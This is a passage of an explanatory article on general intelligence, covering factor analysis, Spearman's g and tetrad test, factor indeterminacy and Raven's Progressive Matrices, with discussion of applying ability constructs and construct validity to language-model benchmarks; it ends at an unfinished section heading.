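# General Intelligence from Spearman to Language Models: g, Raven's Matrices and Whether Ability Constructs Apply to Machines

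## Correlations, factors and what "general ability" means

General intelligence, usually written *g*, is a statistical summary of the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on other kinds. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this tendency in 1904 and attributed it to a single factor common to all the tests. John Raven later built tests for two components of that factor, and in 1941 Raymond Cattell proposed splitting it into fluid intelligence (reasoning on novel problems) and crystallised intelligence (knowledge and skill acquired through experience). All of this work concerned human test takers.

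Since 2023 researchers have run the same kind of analysis on large language models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines a language model as any model that produces natural language. Today's large ones are neural networks whose basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. Models that score well on one test also tend to score well on others, and the analysis yields a general factor. Whether that factor resembles *g* depends on what *g* is in people, which is narrower than the phrase "general intelligence" suggests.

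### Four tests and one factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Researchers compute it by converting each score to its distance above or below the test's average, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), then multiplying each person's two converted scores and averaging the products. The correlation is positive if people who are above average on one test are mostly above average on the other. A correlation of 1 means that either score can be predicted exactly from the other, while 0 means that a straight-line prediction is no better than guessing the average.

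Here is an invented example, with four tests taken by the same large group of people.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Matrix puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | | | |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | | |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |
| *Loading on the factor* | *0.80* | *0.70* | *0.60* | *0.50* |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it is the basic finding that any theory of *g* has to explain.

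The bottom row is not data. It belongs to a model which supposes that one unobserved quantity, *g*, runs through all four tests. A quantity of this kind, inferred from the pattern in observed scores, is a latent variable. The factor loading of a test is the correlation between the test and the factor; *Factor Analysis* (2020), a guide for researchers in medical education, treats anything above 0.30 as a moderate association. For two of the tests the model reads:

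vocabulary = 0.8 × *g* + *u*₁
arithmetic = 0.7 × *g* + *u*₂

Each *u* stands for everything else that affects a score, such as skills that only that test requires or luck on the day. The model assumes that the *u* terms are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another. Multiplying the two equations together and averaging over all the people gives the correlation between the two tests. Every product containing a *u* averages to zero, which leaves 0.8 × 0.7 × (the average of *g*²). Since *g* is in standard-deviation units, that average is 1, and the correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The same rule gives the other five correlations in the table.

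Loadings can also be calculated from correlations, which is how they are estimated for a factor that nobody can observe. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and with matrix puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between those two tests, gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The loadings of arithmetic and matrix puzzles cancel, so 0.64 is the square of vocabulary's loading, which is therefore 0.8. With four tests, four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so the one-factor model can fail to fit, and real test batteries often need further factors.

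*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which looks for factors in the behaviour of AI systems, uses the version for any number of factors, **R** = **ΛΛ**ᵀ + **Ψ**, where **R** is the table of correlations, **Λ** holds the loadings with one column per factor, and **Ψ** holds what is left over for each test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) points out that when there is more than one factor, analysts can rotate the factors, replacing them with mixtures of themselves, and reproduce the correlations equally well. The correlations alone therefore don't determine whether two factors are "verbal" and "spatial" or two blends of these. Analysts choose among the solutions by convention or theory. In an exploratory analysis they let every test load on every factor, and in a confirmatory one they fix some loadings at zero in advance and check whether the restricted model still fits.

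### Shared variance and total variance

The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (the spread of its scores) that is associated with the factor. This is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for digit recall. The average over the four invented tests is 43.5%, which is realistic. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) puts the share for *g* in intelligence tests at 40 to 60%. The rest of each test's variance is unique to it.

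Principal component analysis is a different calculation that many papers use for the same purpose. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that has the largest possible variance, and it does not separate shared variance from unique variance. The first component for the table above accounts for about 57% of the total variance, compared with 43.5% for the factor. Its correlations with the four tests are 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65, all higher than the loadings. These correlations do not follow the product rule, because the first two multiply to roughly 0.65, well above the actual correlation of 0.56.

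Four uncorrelated tests have no common factor, but each of their principal components still accounts for 25% of the variance. So "the first component explains most of the variance" is a weaker statement than it sounds, particularly with few tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for AI, uses factor analysis because a principal component mixes noise specific to one benchmark with any capability the benchmarks share. Factor analysis and principal component analysis give similar results when there are many tests with high loadings.

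### Differences between people, and one person alone

Correlations need a group whose members differ, and a person's score on *g* is a position relative to that group. These calculations therefore don't apply to a test taker considered alone, who has a number of correct answers but no amount of *g*. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) illustrate this with height in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. Suppose that genetic differences account for 80% of the differences in height in a population. It does not follow that 1.60 metres of a two-metre man's height come from his genes and the remaining 40 centimetres from his upbringing. If everyone else died, the 80% would have no meaning, because there would be no differences left for it to describe.

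Even Arthur Jensen, who spent much of his career defending *g*, wrote in 1998 that "*g* is not a mental or cognitive process" and reflects only some of the differences between individuals, though Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues point out that he elsewhere slipped into describing a person's *g* as a cause of that person's career. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) notes that the existence of one general factor does not imply that the brain contains one general intelligence module.

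The factors that describe differences between people can be very different from those that describe how one person's scores vary over time. The psychometrician Peter Molenaar and his co-workers simulated people who each had their own factor structure for this variation over time, with one factor for some and as many as four for others. A single factor still fitted the differences between these people.

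Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 work on nine tasks of perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory on about 100 days over six months. They correlated the tasks across people, as usual, and also across days within each person. On an index that reaches 3 when all nine tasks load equally on the first dimension, the value for correlations between people was 2.93. The value for correlations within people averaged 2.08, and only 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. For almost all tasks, using the correlations between people to predict one person's daily performance worked no better than using that person's own average.

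This is good evidence that the general factor does not describe daily fluctuation. It is weaker evidence about how ability is organised inside a person, because much of what distinguishes one adult from another, such as genes or years of schooling, changes little or not at all in six months.

Researchers dispute what this means for *g* as a cause. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that differences in a latent variable can cause differences in scores between people, but that the standard model does not justify saying that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. They read "Had he been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" as comparing Einstein with somebody else. They accept the parallel sentence about height and reaching a high shelf, because putting a man in platform shoes can have the same effect as replacing him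 with a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence works this way. Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must act within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credited the objection with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

This dependence on a group also applies to machines. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, for example, a model's factor scores show its standing relative to the other models in the sample, so adding or dropping models can change its scores even if the model itself stays the same.

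### The other "general intelligence"

In everyday speech, and usually in AI research, "general intelligence" instead means a high level of ability, or ability across a broad range of tasks. An agent could have this property even if no other agent existed. This is the sense of the phrase in "artificial general intelligence".

Either sense of "general ability" can apply without the other. If everyone scored ten points higher on all four invented tests, every correlation would stay the same, although everyone would be more able. A thousand identical copies of a machine that can do almost anything would all get the same scores, so there would be no variance and no general factor. A population of quite limited agents can have a very strong general factor if those who are slightly better at one task are also slightly better at the rest.

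Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, tried to measure broad ability directly, one agent at a time. They plot the agent's success rate ψ(*h*) against task difficulty *h* and define capability as the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*. Generality is high when the agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. They define it as 1/*S*, where the spread *S* is √(2*M* − Ψ²) and *M* = ∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h*.

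An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above has a capability of 5 and a spread of 0, the most general profile possible. An agent that solves a random half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 because it fails many easy tasks and passes some hard ones.

When the researchers gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people, they found no dominant general factor, since no single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance. Some individuals still scored as very general. The measure requires a scale of difficulty, however, and different scales can rank the same agents differently. Even so, it provides information about how general a system is that factor analysis cannot.

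### Cause or index

A general factor in a set of scores can be interpreted in two ways, which van der Maas and colleagues illustrate with thermometers and an economic index. If you record the temperature in many places with a batch of mediocre thermometers, a factor analysis of the readings will yield one strong factor, temperature, which is a real quantity that makes the readings differ. The reflective interpretation treats the latent variable in the same way, as a cause of the scores. On the formative interpretation, the latent variable is a number computed from the scores, like an economic index, which summarises many correlated figures but causes none of them.

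According to Conway and colleagues, most psychometric models of intelligence treat *g* as reflective, meaning that it causes test performance. They think it is a consequence of test performance instead. If *g* is a cause, anything that raises it should raise scores on every test that loads on it. If it is an index calculated from the scores, coaching people in vocabulary alone will raise it a little without changing their arithmetic scores.

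A good fit does not decide between these readings, since several mechanisms without a general cause can also produce a positive manifold. But the choice of method can rule out one of them. Borsboom (2006) argued that a principal component is formative by construction. The scores determine it, as items determine a total, so it is a mistake to call it their cause, whatever the data look like. Factor analysis at least includes a common cause as a hypothesis. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden go further and argue that the method is hard to justify unless the latent variable is real, because an estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value.

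### Construct validity and benchmarks

An ability that nobody can measure directly is a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about it. The idea comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". No single result establishes construct validity. If a test is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety, its scores should correlate with other signs of anxiety, differ between groups in the expected order, and show little relation to things such as social class, since a strong relation would suggest a rival interpretation. A test can also become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but they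 now trust it over that sense because its readings are more regular and a physical theory explains them.

In AI the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. Kearns applies the same logic to mathematics benchmarks. Two of them should rank models similarly, and their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, researchers have little reason to infer a mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. A strong positive manifold therefore makes it harder to show that a test measures a narrow ability, in models as in people.

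Benchmark developers do not reliably supply this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users want.

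Testing machines also raises the problem of contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. A contaminated model, like a person who has seen a leaked exam, can score well from memory on a test meant to require reasoning. A score that is good evidence of an ability in a person may therefore be poor evidence of it in a machine. Equal scores mean equal ability only if the test relates to the ability in the same way in both groups, a condition psychometricians call measurement invariance.

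## Spearman's general factor and his laws of thought, 1904 to 1927

Spearman's theory began partly as a reply to disappointing results. Psychologists in the 1890s had hoped to learn about intelligence from quick laboratory tests, such as judging which of two tones is higher. At Columbia University, Clark Wissler found that students' scores on such tests correlated on average only 0.06 with their course marks. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, blamed the procedure. The examiners had put students through 22 tests in 45 minutes, three students at a time, while also recording the shape of each student's nose and ears. University students also differ less in ability than schoolchildren, which lowers the correlations.

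### Tones, weights and school marks

Spearman's 1904 argument rests mostly on two groups. One was the 24 oldest children at a village school. Spearman measured the smallest differences in pitch, brightness and weight that each child could detect. He estimated their intelligence from one ranking for cleverness at school and two for common sense. For the common-sense rankings, he asked the oldest child to rank the others, then asked the second-oldest to do the same before the two could discuss it.

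The other group was 33 boys at a preparatory school that mainly trained pupils for Harrow. Spearman used their examination places in classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusted for age, along with a ranking in music and a test of pitch. Twenty-two of the boys took music lessons and could hear much finer differences in pitch than the other eleven, so he left those eleven out of his main results for pitch.

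In the village, all nine correlations between the three senses and the three rankings were positive, with a modest average of 0.38. Spearman's theory depends on how he then adjusted that average.

### Correcting for measurement error

Suppose that every score is the sum of a true value and a random error. The errors are unrelated to anything else, so on average they add nothing to the products from which a correlation comes. They do make the scores more spread out, however, and this shrinks the correlation. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing, and Spearman used it to undo the shrinkage:

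true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

To show that the formula works, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at a target made of numbered bands, both aiming at the same bands in the same order. The numbers the man hit correlated 0.52 with those the woman hit. Two rounds by the man correlated 0.74 with each other, and two by the woman 0.36. The formula gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36) = 1.01, close to the correlation of 1 between the bands they aimed at.

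He then applied it to the village children. The senses correlated with the rankings at 0.38 on average, the rankings for school cleverness and common sense correlated with each other at 0.55, and the three senses correlated with one another at 0.25 on average. This gives 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02 (Spearman printed 1.01). He concluded that whatever the three senses have in common is the same thing that the rankings of intelligence have in common.

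This step is much bolder than the one with the target, because both rounds of shooting measured the same aim, while hearing, sight and the sense of weight may be different abilities. The formula treats all disagreement between them as error, and the lower their agreement, the larger the correction. The result is also sensitive to chance. With only 24 children, the senses could easily have agreed at 0.35 instead of 0.25, and the result would then have been 0.87. In the preparatory school, Spearman had only one measurement of pitch per boy, so he had to assume a reliability of 0.64. On that assumption, the observed correlation of 0.68 between pitch and overall school performance became 0.87. The formula is still standard, but his near-perfect correlations are much less secure.

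### One general factor and many specific ones

Spearman repeated the calculation for twelve pairs of groups of activities and got an average of 1.00. If the activities in every group have the same thing in common, a single factor is enough to account for it. He therefore proposed that each performance depends on a general factor common to all performances and a specific factor unique to that one. This became known as the two-factor theory, although it has a separate specific factor for each test.

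Spearman estimated that each activity's correlation with the general factor ranged from 0.99 for classics to 0.44 for judging weights. Pitch discrimination ranked third at 0.94, above French, English and mathematics. He called the factor a "fundamental function (or group of functions)" and left its psychological nature for later work.

The second argument for the theory was the pattern in the preparatory school's correlations, before any correction for error:

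| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The correlations fall almost without exception as you read down a column or from left to right along a row. Spearman called this arrangement a hierarchy. A single factor would produce this pattern, since a school subject with a high loading on that factor should have relatively high correlations with all the others.

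### The tetrad test

A more exact version of this idea uses four subjects at a time. In a one-factor model, each correlation is the product of two loadings. Four subjects can form two pairs in three different ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always gives the product of all four loadings. The three results should therefore be equal. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, wrote the condition as

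*r*ₐₚ × *r*_bq − *r*_aq × *r*_bp = 0

where *a*, *b*, *p* and *q* are any four tests. He called the left-hand side the tetrad difference. For the four school subjects of 1904 the products are:

| Pairs | Product |
|---|---|
| Classics with French, English with mathematics | 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.531 |
| Classics with English, French with mathematics | 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.523 |
| Classics with mathematics, French with English | 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.469 |

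The first two are nearly identical, while the third is lower by 0.05 to 0.06. That gap is evidence against a single factor only if it is too large to be explained by sampling error, the variation in results that comes from testing a few people instead of everyone. In 1904 Spearman put the probable error of the correlations between school subjects at about 0.01, meaning that half of all chance deviations would be smaller than that. His figure was far too low, since the usual formula gives about 0.06 for a correlation of 0.70 with 33 boys. The larger tetrad differences above have a standard error of roughly 0.07, so a gap of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The full table contains fifteen sets of four, and the largest gap is 0.11 (for French, English, mathematics and pitch), which is also about one standard error.

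One factor fits the 1904 table, but the sample was too small to rule out much else. If a second factor had created a true gap of 0.06, nobody could have detected it.

For two decades researchers had no agreed way to make this allowance, and Spearman later admitted that they had been free to set it "as high or as low" as they pleased. He had tried a substitute test, which measured how closely the columns of a correlation table rise and fall together. Applied to the work of 14 experimenters on 1,463 people, it gave an average of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect hierarchy. But some of the individual results were impossible for true correlations, including one of 1.16 for a study of his own, which suggests that the method overcorrected. By 1927 he had a formula for the probable error of the tetrad difference.

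In the 1927 book, Spearman also showed mathematically that every score splits into a general part *g* and an independent specific part *s* if and only if the tetrad differences are zero throughout a table. The split does not establish a common cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1920, in a passage quoted in *A Gaggle of g's*, that one should expect a hierarchy whenever many causes combine at random.

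### Three laws of cognition

Up to this point the theory contained no account of thinking. Spearman (1923) acknowledged in *The Nature of 'Intelligence' and the Principles of Cognition* that critics had often criticized him for this, and he tried to supply the missing account. He wanted a small set of laws to cover every way a person can come to know something new, and he arrived at three.

According to Spearman's law of apprehension of experience, having an experience tends to make a person immediately aware of its character and of being the one having it. Spearman quotes a participant in an experiment by the German psychologist Narziss Ach. The participant noticed that the earlier trials had taken a long time and resolved, "I will say a rhyme as quickly as possible". He could report this because he knew both what he had thought and that he had made a decision. People can know their feelings,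 sensations, acts of will and thoughts in this way.

The law of eduction of relations is that having two or more things in mind tends to evoke knowledge of a relation between them. "Eduction" means drawing out. A person given the words "good" and "bad" sees that they are opposites. The things need not exist, since anyone who can picture a griffin and a unicorn can tell that they are different. Relations can also have relations between them, as when a listener hears two musical intervals and judges whether they are the same.

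The law of eduction of correlates works in the other direction. A person given one thing and a relation tends to think of the thing that completes the pair. For example, "good" and "opposite of" lead to "bad". Spearman reports that university students sometimes failed at this, and that one gave "careful" as the opposite of "clumsy".

An analogy requires both kinds of eduction. One item from an entrance examination that Spearman set for adults was:

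warmth is to stove as sharpness is to … (fireplace, tool, heat, cut)

The candidate first has to work out that warmth is a property of a stove. They then apply the same relation to sharpness and look for something that has it as a property, which is "tool". Less able candidates sometimes chose "cut", which is associated with sharpness but not related to it in the same way.

Spearman contrasted eduction with reproduction, the recall of something already learned. To complete "The … is the largest flying animal", you have to know some zoology. The opposite of "good" follows from the meaning of the word and the relation, so someone who had never heard "good" and "bad" together could still work it out. But most people have often heard them together, and Spearman accepted that both processes usually contribute to the answer. You therefore can't tell from the item alone which process produced a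 correct response. John Raven later designed his matrices as a test of eduction.

The laws may be only a classification. In each one, Spearman claims only that a piece of knowledge "tends" to arise, without explaining when it will fail to arise or how the mind produces it. The laws were still useful to test designers because they specify what a problem must contain so that people can't solve it from memory alone.

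### How *g* relates to eduction

In the 1927 book, Spearman used the three laws to classify kinds of cognition and examined which of them involved *g*. He found it in almost every kind that testers had studied, although they had hardly studied self-awareness. He rejected the formula that *g* is the power to grasp relations because it would leave out the eduction of correlates and perhaps the apprehension of experience. It would also make *g* a whole ability, when his evidence showed it to be only one factor in any ability.

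Spearman and his collaborators gave eleven tests to 114 children aged about 12 or 13 to see whether some relations involve *g* more than others. After correction for error, the correlations with *g* were 0.74 for drawing inferences, 0.79 for analogies, 0.89 for opposites and 0.92 for judging how likely a statement is. Spearman was surprised at how little the kind of relation mattered.

This supports the view that *g* is general across types of eduction. But one of the eleven tests was a memory test. The children heard a short story and recalled its substance, and their scores correlated 0.79 with *g*, the same as for analogies. Recalling the substance of a story takes some understanding, so eduction may have played a part. Still, on these figures, an apparently reproductive task measured *g* as well as a standard eductive one did. The evidence for a special link between *g* and eduction was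 weaker than the evidence for *g*.

A test's loading, or correlation with *g*, also varied widely between studies. For opposites it was 0.89 here, 0.71 in a study by Carey and 0.37 in one by Webb. These differences could come from the wording of the items, the people tested or the other tests in the battery, and they make it hard to treat a loading as a fixed property of a type of task.

### Mental energy

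In 1923 Spearman offered a physiological guess about why the same person might do well at such different things. He suggested that the whole cortex supplies a common "energy", and that particular groups of neurons act as "engines" that use it. A person's *g* would be the amount of energy available, and each specific factor *s* would be the efficiency of one engine.

The evidence in the 1927 book comes mostly from competition between mental activities. Spearman describes experiments by Alfred Lehmann in which people pulled repeatedly on an ergograph, a device that records muscular effort, while doing mental arithmetic. The arithmetic weakened their pull by 22% in one experiment and 20% in another. Lehmann compared this with water pipes fed by one reservoir, where opening a second pipe reduced the flow from the first by 25% and 24%. In another experiment, Wilhelm Wirth measured how well people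 noticed small changes of brightness in different parts of their field of vision. The total across all the parts stayed the same wherever they directed their attention.

These findings suggest that one person's activities draw on a limited common resource. To explain *g*, the hypothesis also requires that people differ in how much of the resource they have and that those with more of it do better on every test, which the findings don't show. As with the daily fluctuations that Schmiedek and colleagues studied, a pattern within one person need not match the differences between people. Lehmann's work also concerns competition, in which more of one activity means less of another, whereas *g* summarises positive correlations. Both can hold if people differ enough in the total amount of the resource they have, but nobody had measured that amount.

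Spearman knew that the idea of mental energy was speculative. He told readers who disliked it that they could say the mind behaves "as if" such an energy existed, and he kept it out of his definition of *g*. He defined *g* as a magnitude found in whatever the tests have in common, without specifying what it is like. He compared this to betting on a playing card after seeing only its back. Disproving the energy hypothesis would therefore not count against the statistical case for *g*.

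### Group factors

In the strict two-factor theory, *g* is all that tests have in common. Spearman had found an exception in his first study. At the preparatory school, Latin translation and Latin grammar correlated at 0.66, and French prose and French dictation at 0.71, but the average correlation between a Latin paper and a French one was only 0.59. If *g* were the only common factor, the product of the two same-language correlations (0.66 × 0.71 = 0.47) should roughly equal the square of the cross-language average (0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35). The two Latin papers evidently had something in common that the French papers did not.

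Another overlap, between crossing out every *a* on a page and crossing out every *e*, was to be expected. The overlap between memorising syllables and memorising numbers was more troubling, and in 1906 Spearman and his colleague Felix Krueger reported it as a possible sign of a broader ability to memorise. Cyril Burt, whom Spearman thanks as a collaborator in the 1927 book, concluded in a 1917 report on London schoolchildren that school subjects fall into groups, and that subjects within a group correlate more closely than a general factor can explain. A factor common to some but not all tests in a battery became known as a group factor.

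Spearman attributed such cases to overlap between specific factors, which arises when two performances are too similar. He counted performances as "quite different" for as long as the tetrad equation held for them "and no longer". But if the theory covers only tests that differ, and tests differ only if they satisfy the equation, no set of tests can contradict the theory.

Researchers can avoid this problem by judging which tests are similar before looking at the correlations. Anyone can see that two Latin papers are alike without calculating a tetrad difference. The similarity between memory for syllables and memory for numbers is less obvious, and Burt's groups of school subjects were broader still. If we accept such groups, the claim that abilities have only *g* in common is false as a general law, leaving the weaker claim that a general factor exists alongside narrower ones.

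### Scores that are not unique

In 1928 the American mathematician Edwin B. Wilson found that even if the one-factor model fitted perfectly, a person's test scores would not determine how much *g* that person has. The correlations between tests determine the loadings, but with four tests there are four known scores per person and five unknowns, *g* and four specific factors.

The best available estimate of *g* is a weighted sum of the test scores. Its squared correlation with *g* is *R*² = *S* / (1 + *S*), where *S* is the sum of λ² / (1 − λ²) over all the tests and λ is each test's loading on *g*. For four tests with loadings of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, *S* is 3.63 and *R*² is 0.78, so the estimate correlates 0.89 with *g*.

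The remaining 22% of the variance in *g* is unrelated to any of the test scores. *g* is the sum of the estimate and this remainder. A second variable, equal to the estimate minus the remainder, has the same variance as *g* and the same correlation with every test, so it fits the model equally well. The correlation between the two versions is 2*R*² − 1, or 0.57. Two researchers could therefore both be right about all the correlations and still disagree substantially about who has more *g*.

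Adding tests reduces the problem. With forty tests that each load 0.60, *R*² rises to 0.96 and the two versions must correlate at 0.91 or higher. Spearman could therefore reply that a large enough battery makes *g* as determinate as anyone likes. But this requires dozens of tests with nothing in common except *g*, and group factors make those hard to find.

### The indifference of the indicator

If tests have only *g* in common, their content doesn't matter for measuring it. Spearman called this the theorem of the indifference of the indicator. He held that even "the most ridiculous 'stunts'" will measure *g* as well as any other test, provided that their correlation with *g* is equally high. When many different tests are pooled, each test's specific factor enters the total only once, while *g* enters every time and comes to dominate.

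Spearman thought that this explained the success of Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon's 1905 scale for schoolchildren, the first widely used intelligence test. Binet said that he was measuring judgement, but he also included tests of memory and the senses, though his own theory gave him no reason to. Spearman thought the scale worked because it combined such different tests.

The doctrine seems to make *g* unfalsifiable, because a test that correlates weakly with the others is called a poor indicator, and two tests that correlate too strongly are said to overlap. Spearman's handling of awkward cases does little to dispel this suspicion. When teachers and tests disagreed about a child, he usually looked for a fault in the teacher's estimate. One boy whose teachers thought he lacked intelligence turned out to be deaf and relying on lip-reading. Another rose from the bottom quarter of his class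 to the top after treatment for worms. But such cases cannot show that the tests were right in general, because nobody looked as hard for reasons to doubt the tests.

In its defence, the theorem makes a prediction that could easily be wrong. Spearman stated in 1923 that two large pools of diverse tests should rank people in nearly the same order, even if the pools have no test in common. If each pool contains ten tests that load 0.60 on *g* and have nothing else in common, the two totals should have a correlation of 0.85, which should approach 1 as the pools grow. If the tests in each pool also load 0.40 on a group factor of their own, as they might if one pool were verbal and the other spatial, the correlation would be only 0.63, and adding more tests of the same kinds could not raise it above 0.69. A researcher who chose the pools in advance could tell these outcomes apart.

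Spearman reports that nearly all the tables of abilities satisfy the tetrad criterion, while bodily dimensions and other non-mental measurements do not, so positive correlations alone are not enough to meet it. A comparison of test scores and academic success for about a thousand students at University College London gave a further check. Many students did well on the tests and badly in their studies, which Spearman put down mostly to a preference for games and parties, but hardly any did badly on the tests and well in their studies. If the tests had been measuring something irrelevant to academic work, both kinds of mismatch should have been common.

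The rule for overlaps is therefore unfalsifiable when researchers apply it after seeing the results, but the indifference of the indicator can be tested. That theorem, in its strict form, is false wherever there are group factors, because the general factor of a mostly verbal battery will lean towards verbal ability. Researchers can measure how far it is false only if they choose the tests for some reason other than their correlations. Spearman observed that the makers of test batteries in his day usually tried out a large number of tests and kept those with the highest correlations with the rest.

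## Raven's matrices and the eductive–reproductive distinction, from 1936

Spearman was content to measure *g* with a large mixture of tests. His student John C. Raven, who worked in the research department of the Royal Eastern Counties Institution in Colchester, thought the mixture was part of the problem. In *Matrix Tests*, Raven (1940) made two complaints about tests that report a mental age or an IQ (then mental age as a percentage of actual age): nobody could satisfactorily define what they measured, and nobody could be sure that all the children taking them had had the same chance to pick up the necessary general knowledge. Test designers tried to get round this by asking many varied questions. Raven replied that variety limits the harm from any one bad question, but also makes bad questions more likely and harder to spot.

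### Two scores instead of one IQ

Raven wanted to measure Spearman's two processes separately. He asked for "a good test of eduction and good tests of repetitive ability", where "repetitive" covered habit and recall. His son, also called John Raven, defines the two abilities more fully in *The Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Raven, 2000). Eductive ability is the ability to make sense of confusion and form the high-level ideas that make complexity manageable. Reproductive ability is the ability to absorb, recall and reproduce information that people have made explicit and passed on.

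The elder Raven introduced the Progressive Matrices in 1936 to test eductive ability. Each problem shows a pattern with a piece missing, and the test taker picks the right piece from a set of options. To test reproductive ability, he produced the Mill Hill Vocabulary Scale, a list of 88 words in order of difficulty. In the most widely used versions, people define half the words themselves and choose a meaning from a list for the other half.

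Raven had some early evidence that a single IQ could mislead. He gave the matrices and a revised version of Binet's scale to 131 children at a child guidance clinic and sorted them into five classes on each test. The two classifications mostly agreed, but eight children were placed more than one class apart. Three of these had IQs above 130 but only average matrix scores. All three were unusually fluent talkers who had failed at secondary school and reacted with antisocial behaviour. Another four had superior matrix scores but IQs between 90 and 109. According to the notes on one boy, his mother had kept him out of school and shut him up in a bedroom, hoping to have him classed as mentally subnormal.

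Raven concluded that verbal fluency can inflate an IQ score and that missed schooling can lower it. The cases fit this conclusion but are weak evidence for it, because any two imperfect tests will disagree badly about a few children by chance, and he looked for explanations only where the tests had disagreed.

### A matrix problem, step by step

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, explain the adult form of the test with a problem that combines three rules. In an invented problem with the same rules, every cell contains a shape with a line through it.

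| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | diamond, black vertical line | square, striped vertical line | triangle, clear vertical line |
| Row 2 | square, clear horizontal line | triangle, black horizontal line | diamond, striped horizontal line |
| Row 3 | triangle, striped slanting line | diamond, clear slanting line | ? |

The shapes in the top row are a diamond, a square and a triangle, and the second row has the same three in a different order. The relation is that every row contains each shape once. The third row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing shape is a square.

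The lines follow the same kind of relation, with black, striped and clear each appearing once in a row, and the third row lacks a black one. Their direction follows a different relation, staying the same within a row and changing from one row to the next, so the missing line must slant like the others in its row. The answer is a square with a black slanting line.

In Spearman's terms, working out what connects the cells of a row is the eduction of relations. Seeing that the second row repeats the relation in the first is the eduction of a relation between relations. Using the relation to produce the square, the black fill and the slant is the eduction of correlates.

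The adult test offers eight possible answers, so a blind guess is right one time in eight. Some wrong answers satisfy only part of the rules. For example, someone who had worked out the shapes and the direction but not the fill might choose a square with a striped slanting line.

### Forms of the test and rising difficulty

The Standard Progressive Matrices has 60 problems in five sets of 12. Each set has its own theme and starts with a problem meant to be self-evident. The problems then get harder, so that test takers learn from the early ones how to approach the later ones. The Coloured Progressive Matrices has 36 problems and is for young children and less able adults. The Advanced Progressive Matrices is for more able people and has 12 practice problems followed by 36 harder ones.

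The easiest matrix problems are like finding the piece that fits a hole in patterned wallpaper. Harder ones require reasoning by analogy, and Raven found that children usually begin to solve these in their ninth year. On an experimental version with 65 problems, the average score was 20.6 for children aged 8 to 9, 42.5 for those aged 13 to 14, 44.2 for soldiers and 54.3 for university students.

A single total therefore covers tasks of different kinds. *The Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children* (Smirni, 2020) reports results for 947 Sicilian children who took the coloured form, and divides the problems into three groups identified by earlier factor analyses. Six-year-olds solved an average of 10.8 of the 11 simple pattern completions, but only 1.9 of the 10 problems that called for closure and abstract reasoning. At eleven and a half, the average on those 10 problems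 was 5.7. A child who fails the simple completions may have trouble with attention or visual perception, but a low total does not distinguish such trouble from difficulty with analogies.

On the advanced form, error rates among 2,256 British adults rise almost steadily from near zero on the first problems to very high on the last (partly because some people ran out of time). According to Carpenter and colleagues, who had access to Raven's personal notes, he originally ranked the types of problem by intuition and clinical experience. Later editions used these error rates to select and order the problems. So the order shows which problems people find hard but doesn't explain why.

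### What makes a matrix problem hard

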